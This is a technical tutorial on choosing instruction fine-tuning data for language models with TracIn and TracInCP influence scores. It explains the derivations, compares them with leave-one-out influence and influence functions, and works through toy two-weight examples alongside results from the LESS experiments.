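# Selecting fine-tuning data with TracIn influence scores

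## Choosing which instruction data to fine-tune on

Data selection for fine-tuning means picking, from a large collection of training examples, a small subset that will make a language model better at a particular task. One family of methods gives each example an influence score, which estimates how much training on it would change the model's error on another example, and keeps the examples with the highest scores. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known of these scores, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) as a tool for analysing training data. Xia, Malladi and colleagues adapted it to language models in *LESS* (2024) and trained on only the top-scoring 5% of about 270,000 examples. Researchers still disagree about how much better a model does when trained on such a subset instead of a random one.

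### Instruction fine-tuning

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training models after pretraining.

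Instruction fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of instructions and desired responses. In one example from Xia and colleagues, the instruction is to name the third daughter of Alice's parents, whose other two daughters are Amy and Jessy, and the response is "The name of the third daughter is Alice". Developers wrap every pair in the same markers to show where the user's text ends and the response begins.

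Public collections of such pairs are large and mixed. The one Xia and colleagues used has 270,679 pairs from four datasets: Flan V2 (100,000 pairs built from older language-processing datasets), CoT (100,000 problems with the reasoning written out), Dolly (15,011 pairs that people wrote from scratch) and Open Assistant 1 (55,668 pairs, also human-written). The collection a developer chooses from is called the candidate pool.

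### Loss, gradients and training steps

Training needs a number for how badly the model does on a pair. Write the pair as $z=(x,y)$, with $x$ the instruction and $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, and let $w$ stand for the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss is

$$\ell(w,z)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p_w(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}),$$

where $p_w$ is the probability the model gives to each correct token, having seen the instruction and the response so far. Take the response about Alice and count each of its eight words as one token. If the model gives probability 0.9 to each of the first seven words and only 0.1 to "Alice", the loss is 0.38. Raise the last probability to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.12. About three quarters of the original loss came from the one word that needed any thought.

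The sum includes only the response tokens. The instruction serves as context, and developers mask its tokens out of the loss because they want the model to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) uses the same masked loss but adds up the token losses without dividing by $T$. Xia and colleagues take the average, as here, and the choice matters when influence scores compare long responses with short ones.

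The gradient $\nabla\ell(w,z)$ is a vector with one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_t).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss on some example is $(w-3)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 4 and the gradient is $-4$. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. A learning rate of 1 moves the weight to 5, past the best value of 3, and the loss is 4 again. A larger rate would increase the loss. The gradient describes the loss only close to the current weights, so it is reliable only for small steps. Fine-tuning takes small steps. The RLHF Book chapter gives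 a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining the open model OLMo 2 and $1\times10^{-5}$ for its instruction tuning.

In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a minibatch, a group of $b$ examples. If the minibatch is random, this average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and its variance falls as $1/b$, as the textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* explains. Xia and colleagues trained for four epochs, or passes through all the training examples, with minibatches of 128. At that size, a subset of 13,533 examples (5% of their pool) takes 106 steps an epoch and 424 in total, compared with 8,460 for the full pool. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, during training, often one at the end of each epoch.

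Most fine-tuning replaces the plain step above with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size. When Xia and colleagues tried both methods on a random quarter of their data, Adam's average score over three benchmarks was 46.9, compared with 44.0 for plain gradient descent.

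LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to some of its layers. In the *LESS* experiments, the matrices added to Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, held 135 million weights, or 1.95% of the model's size.

### The selection problem

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about a passage in any of nine languages and has one worked example in each. Those nine examples are the target set. The candidate pool contains hundreds of thousands of pairs, few of them obviously about the task, and the developer must choose $K$ of them to train on, where $K$ is the budget.

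Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, put the question formally. Let $D=\{z_1,\dots,z_N\}$ be the pool, $S$ a subset of it with $K$ members, and $w_S$ the weights that result from fine-tuning on $S$. The ideal subset is

$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=K}\;\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P}\big[\ell(w_S,z')\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of examples in the target task, so that the expectation is the average loss over everything the task might throw at the model. Nobody has access to $P$. The developer has only the target set $z'_1,\dots,z'_M$, and minimises the average loss on that instead:

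$$\hat S=\arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=K}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(w_S,z'_m).$$

The substitution relies on a few examples to represent the task. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, the target set for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has 8 examples, while the test set has 1,319. Their largest target set, for the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, has 81. If these examples represent the task badly, even a perfect solution to the second problem may be a poor solution to the first.

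A second version of the problem is to find the subset that maximises a measure of success, such as accuracy, instead of the one that minimises the loss (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*). Lowering the loss usually improves such measures too, but a lower loss on a written-out answer does not guarantee more correct answers. Influence methods need a loss they can differentiate, so they use the first version with the aim of also improving the measure of success.

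A target set has only a handful of examples, which is enough to identify a task but usually too few to teach it, even though they are exactly the right kind of data. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three models directly on the target sets for three benchmarks. This beat the untuned model in three of the nine cases and did worse in the other six.

The obvious way to solve the selection problem is to fine-tune on every possible subset and keep the best. Each subset needs its own training run, because $w_S$ does not exist until someone has trained on $S$. The number of subsets is

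$$\binom{N}{K}=\frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}.$$

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 examples from a toy pool of 100, and fine-tuning on every subset at one minute per run would take 143 years. For choosing 13,533 examples from the *LESS* pool of 270,679, the number of subsets has more than 23,000 digits. Faster runs would not make a search of that size feasible.

The usual solution is to score each example separately and keep the $K$ best, which requires $N$ scores instead of $\binom{N}{K}$ training runs. Each score must take much less compute than a fine-tuning run, since one run per example would mean 270,679 runs. TracIn computes the scores from gradients at saved checkpoints. Scoring examples separately also assumes that their benefits add up. Two copies of an excellent example both get an excellent score, although the second adds little to what the model learns from the first.

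### Why a smaller set might be better

It is not obvious that anyone should throw training data away. The main reason to do so is that instruction data can hurt. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, on a dozen instruction datasets one at a time and then on mixtures of them, and tested each result on the same benchmarks. Some of their scores:

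| Training data | MMLU (factual knowledge) | GSM (school mathematics) | BBH (hard reasoning) | TyDiQA (questions in many languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 |
| Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1 together | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 |

SuperNI, a collection of older language-processing tasks with written instructions, gave the best multilingual score in the table but severely damaged the model's reasoning. GPT4-Alpaca, whose responses came from OpenAI models, helped slightly with mathematics but almost halved the multilingual score. Whether data is harmful therefore depends on what the model is being trained to do. A filter for general quality would have missed both cases, which is the reason to give the selection method a target set.

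The last row of the table weakens the argument somewhat. CoT made up about 40% of that mixture, and the other 60% had little to do with mathematics, yet the mixture scored 38.5 on GSM, compared with 40.0 for CoT alone. Data that does harm by itself may do much less when mixed with useful data. Xia and colleagues, whose pool comes from the same four collections, suggest that it contains "irrelevant or detrimental" examples for specific tasks, but they offer this as a hypothesis to explain their results and did not test it by removing only those examples.

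Redundant pairs, which repeat what other pairs already teach, are harmless but unnecessary. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models tuned on all of its data did worse than models tuned on a selected tenth, and attributes this to a mixture of redundancy and noise.

Training on 5% of the pool takes a twentieth of the steps, which helps a developer who wants to try many settings or adapt one model to many tasks. But *Chasing Random* (2024), which compared selection strategies across datasets and budgets, found that selecting the data often costs more than fine-tuning on the full pool. For influence scores, the saving depends on reusing the same gradient computations for several tasks.

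### Three comparisons

Almost any sample of instruction data will change a base model a good deal, if only by showing it what an answer looks like. Measuring what the selection adds therefore requires a random baseline, which is a model fine-tuned by the same recipe on $K$ examples drawn at random from the same pool. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how results can mislead without one. A model fine-tuned on 62,562 reasoning examples had a mean score of 69.5, and a model fine-tuned on only the quarter with the best-structured reasoning also scored 69.5. The selection rule would have seemed successful if the experimenters had not also fine-tuned a model on a random quarter, which scored 69.0. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, whereas they had predicted a gain of more than two points.

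A single random subset can give unusually good or bad results by chance, so the random baseline needs several. Xia and colleagues drew three, and *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used five, which allowed a significance test of each selection method against the spread of the random results.

Comparing against a model fine-tuned on the full pool shows whether discarding data hurt performance. A selected subset can beat a random one by a wide margin and still do worse than the full pool, in which case selection only reduces the amount of training. The comparison is a little awkward because, at a fixed number of epochs, the full-pool model also takes many more training steps. Xia and colleagues tried training on the small subsets for more epochs, saw no improvement, and used the same number of epochs for every model.

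People tend to forget to compare against the untuned model. This comparison matters most for strong base models, which may already do the task about as well as the pool can teach them. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests selection only on datasets where fine-tuning improved on the untuned model by at least 10 percentage points. Much of the earlier work had no such check, and Nayak and colleagues criticise it for leaving the untuned model out. In the results of Xia and colleagues, Llama-2-13B scored 53.4 on MMLU after fine-tuning on a random 5% of the pool, 54.0 on the selected 5% and 54.5 on the full pool. The untuned model scored 55.3, so leaving it out would hide the fact that fine-tuning lowered the score in all three cases.

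## The TracIn score

Keeping the $K$ best examples requires a score for every example in the pool. TracIn computes these scores from the history of a training run. Each step updates the weights to reduce the loss on one example, and that update also changes the loss on every other example. TracIn attributes those changes to the example used in that step.

### Idealised influence

Pruthi and colleagues begin with an exact score and approximate it afterwards. Suppose a model trains on the examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, one per step, and its weights go from $w_0$ to $w_T$. Let $z'$ be the example whose loss matters, which in data selection comes from the target set. The idealised influence of $z$ on $z'$ is the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over the steps that use $z$:

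$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\big].$$

If training passes through the data four times, the sum has four terms. A positive score means that the loss on $z'$ fell.

A model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for an input $x$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer. The gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, the error times the input. The weights start at $(0,0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The two training examples are A, with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, and B, with $x=(0,1)$ and $y=1$. The target has $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1$.

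At the start the model predicts 0 for the target, so the target's loss is 0.5. The gradient on A is $(-1,0)$, and the step on A moves the weights to $(0.1,0)$. This raises the target prediction to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.405, so A has an idealised influence of 0.095. The step on B moves the weights to $(0.1,0.1)$ and lowers the loss to 0.32, so B has an idealised influence of 0.085.

The two scores add up to 0.18, which is exactly how far the target's loss fell, from 0.5 to 0.32. This is true of any run that uses one example per step. Every step belongs to exactly one example, so adding up the scores of all the examples counts every step once:

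$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z')=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\big]=\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z').$$

The last equality holds because each loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Pruthi and colleagues compare this with the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points by integrating its gradient along a path between them.

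Because of the sum property, the scores fully account for the change in loss during one run, but they don't measure quality. A and B are symmetric, and A scores higher only because it came first, when the error on the target was larger. In the opposite order, B would get 0.095 and A 0.085. The scores also depend on the length of training. If the model keeps cycling through A and B, its prediction for the target passes the right answer in the seventh pass, and every later step on either example increases the target's loss. The weights end up at $(1,1)$, where the prediction is 2 and the loss is again 0.5. The scores of A and B then sum to zero, although the two examples determined everything the model learned.

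### From loss changes to gradients

Computing the idealised score directly would mean measuring the loss on every target example after every step, with the targets already known when training starts. Pruthi and colleagues replace the measurement with an estimate. Write $g_t(z)$ for $\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$, the gradient on $z$ at step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ for the change in the weights. When that change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

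$$\ell(w_t+\Delta_t,\,z')=\ell(w_t,z')+g_t(z')\cdot\Delta_t+O\big(\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2\big).$$

In plain gradient descent $\Delta_t=-\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)$. Substituting this and dropping the last term, which shrinks with the square of the learning rate, leaves

$$\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\approx\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)\cdot g_t(z').$$

Adding this up over the steps that use $z$ gives the score that Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn:

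$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large and positive when both examples would change the same weights in the same way, and zero when they would change entirely different weights. An example that was never used in training has no terms in the sum, so its score is zero. This is a problem for data selection, where the pool consists of such examples. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, avoids it.

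In the two-weight model, the gradients at the first step are $(-1,0)$ on A and $(-1,-1)$ on the target. Their dot product is 1, so the estimate for A is 0.100, compared with an actual drop of 0.095. At the second step, the gradient is $(0,-1)$ on B and has shrunk to $(-0.9,-0.9)$ on the target, so the estimate for B is 0.090, compared with an actual drop of 0.085. Both estimates are 0.005 too high because they follow a straight line, while the loss curve flattens as the prediction improves.

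The learning rate determines how much this matters. At a rate of 0.01, the estimate for A is 0.01 and the actual drop is 0.00995, so the error is half a percent instead of 5%. At a rate of 1, the estimates are far off. The step on A moves the target prediction to 1 and lowers its loss by 0.5, to zero, but the formula gives a drop of 1. The gradient on the target is then zero, so the estimate for B is zero, but the step on B moves the prediction to 2 and raises the loss by 0.5.

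Fine-tuning uses learning rates at which the approximation should hold, and two studies have checked it directly on real networks. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network of 240,000 weights on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each training step with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This shows that the estimates rise and fall with the actual changes, but not whether they are always too high, as they are in the two-weight model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the error on the language model GPT-2 in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They found that the first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10% of the true value, and that including the next term of the Taylor expansion reduced the error to under 4%.

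Both checks cover single steps of a completed run. They support the arithmetic of the score, but they don't test whether training on the highest-scoring examples would produce a better model. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step, needs a different formula.

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as on their directions. If A had the same input but the right answer were 5, its gradient would be $(-5,0)$ and it would score 0.5 instead of 0.1. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out that gradient lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude across a training set. The longest gradients usually come from examples that the model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. These examples can appear influential for almost any target,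 ahead of examples that are much more relevant to it.

### Proponents and opponents

Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent of $z'$, and one with a negative score an opponent. To add an opponent to the two-weight model, let a third example C have the same input as A, $x=(1,0)$, and the contrary answer $y=-1$. The model trains on it after A and B:

| Step | Weights afterwards | Loss on target afterwards | Actual drop | Estimate |
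|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.320 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.1) | 0.414 | −0.094 | −0.088 |

The step on C undoes everything the model learned from A and slightly more. The actual drops still sum to the overall drop, 0.086, while the estimates sum to 0.102. Only the idealised scores sum exactly to the overall drop, but the estimates come close when the steps are small.

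Earlier work called proponents "helpful" and opponents "harmful". Pruthi and colleagues wanted more neutral words because the target itself may be wrong. Suppose someone mislabels the target above as $-1$. Its gradient at the starting weights becomes $(1,1)$, so A and B become opponents and C becomes a proponent. A score describes the effect on the loss for the answer as written, so a developer who puts a bad answer into the target set will select data that teaches that answer.

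Opponents in real data need not be errors either. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories and looked for the opponents of the article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish politician whose category is "office holder". After they set aside misclassified articles, the three strongest opponents were all in the category "artist": a Renaissance poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was one. All three labels are correct, but training on these articles raises the loss on Azaña because it makes the model more likely to classify articles that mention politics as "artist".

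### Minibatches

The idealised score doesn't extend to real training steps, which use many examples at once. A step on a minibatch produces one change in the loss, and Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it among the examples. An equal split is simple but hides the opponents. If the two-weight model takes its first step on A, B and C together, the loss on the target falls by 0.033. An equal split credits each example with 0.011 of that fall, including C, which pushed the model the wrong way.

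The first-order form solves this problem because the gradient of a minibatch is the average of its members' gradients. The estimate for a step on a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples is therefore a sum with one term per member, and each member can keep its own term:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

In the batch of three, A and B each get 0.033 and C gets $-0.033$. The order of A and B no longer matters, since both gradients are computed at the same weights.

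Wang, Mittal and colleagues later gave this division a firmer basis. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds to the team's winnings, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Wang, Mittal and colleagues treated the examples in a batch as the players and the first-order estimate of the change in loss as the winnings, and proved that the Shapley values are exactly the TracIn terms. The result depends on the first-order approximation, under which no example affects the value of another. When they kept the second-order term, an example lost value if the batch contained others like it. For A, B and C, the Shapley values of the actual drop in loss are 0.0328, 0.0328 and $-0.0328$, close to the first-order estimates of 0.0333, 0.0333 and $-0.0333$.

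### Leave-one-out influence and influence functions

Most earlier work on influence asked a different question: how would the loss on $z'$ change if the training set had not contained $z$? Write $w_S$ for the weights after training on the whole set $S$ and $w_{S\setminus z}$ for the weights after training without $z$. The leave-one-out influence is

$$\text{LOO}(z,z')=\ell(w_{S\setminus z},z')-\ell(w_S,z'),$$

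which is positive when the loss would have been higher without $z$.

After one pass over A and B, the loss on the target is 0.32. Training on only A or only B gives 0.405. The leave-one-out influence of each example is therefore 0.085, so A no longer has the advantage that TracIn gave it for coming first. The sum property no longer holds either, since the two values add up to 0.17 and the loss fell by 0.18.

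Applying the definition to a training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that even this count is too low, because two runs on identical data end with different weights if their random seeds differ. The effect of removing one example can be smaller than this variation, so each measurement needs several runs.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result without retraining. Statisticians developed them for simple models, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. The method assumes that training has found the weights $\hat w$ with the lowest possible average loss. It gives $z$ slightly more weight in that average and works out how far the best weights would shift. Removing $z$ corresponds to reducing its weight from $1/n$ to zero, and the gradient on $z'$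 converts the resulting shift into a change in loss:

$$\text{IF}(z,z')=\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w,z),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2\ell(\hat w,z_i).$$

The formula contains the same two gradients as TracIn, but both are taken at the final weights. The inverse of $H$ replaces the learning rate. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, many examples constrain the weights, so removing one barely moves them. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. Suppose the two-weight model has ten training examples, nine with the input $(1,0)$ and one with $(0,1)$. Its Hessian has 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the inverse has about 1.1 and 10. A gradient of a given length therefore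 counts nine times as much along the second weight, which only one example constrains.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For the 135 million LoRA weights in the *LESS* experiments, it would have about $1.8\times10^{16}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang instead approximate its product with the target's gradient without forming the matrix, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this can still take several hours for one target example. TracIn needs no second derivatives or matrix inversion, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes it from the Hessian-based methods on this basis.

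How well the estimate matches real retraining depends on the model. Koh and Liang tested it on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point. They took the 500 MNIST training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image, retrained without each one, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and training rarely reaches a lowest point. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that for neural networks the estimates often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They match a different quantity much more closely, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe as the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were.

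*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports that influence functions had a correlation of 0.328 with the true leave-one-out results when the model trained with plain gradient descent, and 0.357 with Adam. There is no such figure for TracIn, because TracIn does not estimate leave-one-out retraining. A second test, which is closer to data selection, covered both methods. It retrains the model on random subsets, adds up the scores of each subset's members, and checks whether the totals rank the retrained models correctly. With plain gradient descent, TracIn's rank correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.009 for influence functions and 0.271 for the best method, which the paper introduces. TracIn clearly beat influence functions, but a correlation of 0.187 makes it a weak guide to which subset will produce the better model.

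### Two identical copies

TracIn and leave-one-out influence differ most when the training set repeats itself. Add an exact copy of A to the two-weight model's training set, drop C, and change the target's answer to 2, so that a model that has fully learned A and B gets it right. The loss on the target starts at 2. Train in the order A, copy, B, over and over, until the weights settle at $(1,1)$ and the loss reaches zero. The exact scores are:

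| Example | Idealised influence | Leave-one-out influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.645 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 0.556 | 0 |
| A and its copy together | 1.201 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.799 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out influence gives each copy a score of zero because the other copy teaches the model the same thing. This score is right for deciding whether one particular example is dispensable, but it is a poor measure of what the model learned from, and applying it to many examples at once is dangerous. A developer who deleted everything with a score of zero would delete both copies, the first weight would never leave zero, and the loss would be 0.5. Pruthi and colleagues make this objection to leave-one-out influence. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) explains it by separating the information that only one example carries, which is all that removing that example takes away, from the information it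 shares with others.

The same thing happens with real text. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports a mean self-influence (the influence of an example on its own loss) of 0.495 for records with near-duplicates in the training set, compared with 1.410 for unique records. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated records far better, with a mean overlap score of 0.363 between their output and the original text, compared with 0.070 for the unique records.

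Influence functions do even worse on the two-weight example. At the weights $(1,1)$ the model fits every training example perfectly, so every training gradient is zero. The formula therefore gives zero for B as well, although removing B would raise the loss by 0.5. Yang and colleagues show that the formula gives zero for any example that the model fits without error.

TracIn gives the copies 60% of the credit between them. But it gives two indistinguishable examples different scores, again because one came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in real runs the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude, although they are equal on average over random orderings.

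A worse problem for data selection is that the copy gets 0.556 for contributing nothing. The final model would be exactly the same without it. Some of that credit comes at the expense of B, which would score 0.974 if the copy were absent. TracIn records how much the loss fell at each step and takes no account of whether a later step would have produced the same fall. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give a formula that does. If a run skips $z$ at step $s$ and is otherwise the same, its final weights are $w'_T$ instead of $w_T$, and

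$$\ell(w'_T,z')-\ell(w_T,z')\approx\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(w_T,z')^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(w_s,z),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ the Hessian for the examples used at step $k$. Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrinks or alters the change that $z$ made to the weights. The first step on A moves the first weight by 0.1. The copy then corrects a tenth of whatever error remains, which is smaller if A has already been there, so only 0.09 of A's contribution survives the next step, and after many passes almost none. TracIn contains no such factors and credits A with the full 0.1.

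Neither notion was designed for choosing a subset, where the developer wants to know what an example would add to the others already chosen. When the pool contains near-duplicates, summing their scores counts the same benefit twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this double counting to the first-order approximation that makes the scores additive. In real retraining, the effects of examples are not additive.

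## TracInCP

Running TracIn as defined is impractical for a large model. Each term in the sum uses the weights from a particular training step, so a developer would have to save a copy of the weights at every step. The full-pool run of Xia and colleagues took 8,460 steps and trained 135 million LoRA weights. At four bytes per weight, the copies would fill 4.6 terabytes. The developer could instead compute the dot products during training, but would then need to know the target before training starts and retrain for each new target.

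Data selection also requires scores for examples the run never used, and TracIn gives them all a score of zero. Pruthi and colleagues address these problems with a second version of the score, TracInCP, which requires only a few checkpoints.

### The formula and its assumptions

Let $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$ be $k$ checkpoints saved during a run, and let $\eta_i$ be the learning rate between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$. As before, $g_t(z)$ is the gradient on $z$ at the weights $w_t$. Then

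$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\big(g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z')\big).$$

The terms are the same as TracIn's, but the sum is over checkpoints, and every example gets a term at every checkpoint.

Pruthi and colleagues derive this formula from TracIn with three assumptions. First, the run uses each training example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, as it does if developers save a checkpoint at the end of every epoch. Second, the learning rate stays constant between checkpoints. Third, the weights at the next checkpoint approximate the unsaved weights at the step that used the example.

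Real runs often break the first two assumptions, usually with little effect on the ranking. If a run passes through the data 30 times between checkpoints, the formula counts only one in 30 visits to each example. The scores are then too small, but their order is unchanged if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. For unevenly spaced checkpoints, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, multiply each term by the number of steps that the checkpoint represents. The learning rate may matter less than the formula suggests. Pruthi and colleagues cut it by a factor of 1,000 while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, yet weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results. They tested this only on finding mislabelled images, not on choosing training data.

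The procedure is short:

1. Train the model, saving checkpoints and the learning rate that applied before each one.
2. Load a checkpoint.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the target.
4. For each example in the pool, compute the gradient of its loss, take the dot product with the target's gradient, multiply by the learning rate and add the result to the example's running total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other checkpoints. The totals are the scores.

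Step 4 accounts for nearly all the computation. Scoring the 270,679 pairs in the *LESS* pool at four checkpoints requires computing about 1.08 million gradients. The program can discard each gradient after computing its dot product, so memory is a smaller problem than time.

### The order effect

If the two-weight model saves a checkpoint after its first pass over A and B, the weights there are $(0.1,0.1)$. The gradient at those weights is $(-0.9,0)$ on A, $(0,-0.9)$ on B and $(-0.8,-0.8)$ on the target. Both dot products are 0.72, and multiplying by the learning rate of 0.1 gives A and B a score of 0.072 each. TracIn scored A at 0.100 and B at 0.090 because A came first. TracInCP computes both examples' gradients at the same weights, so the order no longer matters.

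Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement on the idealised score because another run would visit the examples in a different order. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that TracInCP always gives identical examples identical scores, which brings it closer to the average TracIn score over many random orderings. But each copy still gets full credit, so near-duplicates remain a problem.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a line of work that takes training order into account. In this view, the same example can have different effects at different points in training, so the right thing to study is one particular use of it. That makes sense for explaining a finished model, but a developer choosing a subset will shuffle it before training, so an example's place in an earlier run doesn't help them choose.

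The stand-in weights make the scores somewhat less accurate. The scores of A and B add up to 0.144, but the loss on the target fell by 0.18, because the errors, and the gradients with them, have shrunk by the end of the pass. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead treats the examples between two checkpoints as if the run had used them at the earlier one. In the two-weight model, this gives A and B 0.1 each, and the total of 0.2 is too high. A and B tie under both methods.

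### Scoring examples that the run never used

Example C has the same input as A but the opposite answer, $-1$, and the run on A and B did not use it. Its gradient at the checkpoint is $(1.1,0)$, so its dot product with the target's gradient is $-0.88$ and its score is $-0.088$. TracInCP computes this score without taking a step on C. When the model did take that step from these weights, the first-order estimate was also $-0.088$, and the loss on the target rose by 0.094.

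The TracInCP score approximates the influence an example would have had if the run had trained on it at each checkpoint, which Pruthi and colleagues call the counterfactual interpretation. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that the score is counterfactual even for examples in the training set, because the step at a checkpoint probably used some other example.

Data selection depends on this interpretation, which lets a developer fine-tune briefly on a random part of the pool, save checkpoints and use them to score every example in the pool.

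Pruthi and colleagues warn that an unused example had no effect on the checkpoints used to score it. Each hypothetical step starts from weights that other data produced, and none of these steps changes the next checkpoint. In the two-weight model, if the run makes three passes over A and B and saves a checkpoint after each, C gets a total score of $-0.220$. Adding C to all three passes raises the target's final loss from 0.105 to 0.284, an increase of 0.179. The score therefore has the right sign but overstates the harm by about a quarter. This is an easy case, with only three examples and small steps. A model fine-tuned on a selected 5% of a pool may end up much further from the checkpoints used to select its data.

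### Which checkpoints to use

The choice of checkpoints can change which examples come out on top. If the run on A and B continues, the scores at a single checkpoint are:

| Checkpoint | Weights | Loss on target | Score of A and of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.320 | 0.072 | −0.088 |
| After pass 3 | (0.271, 0.271) | 0.105 | 0.033 | −0.058 |
| After pass 10 | (0.651, 0.651) | 0.046 | −0.011 | 0.050 |
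| After many passes | (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.200 |

A and B begin as proponents and become opponents once the model's prediction for the target passes the right answer. C changes from an opponent to a proponent, because it now lowers a weight that is too large. At the end, the model fits A and B perfectly, so their gradients and scores are zero.

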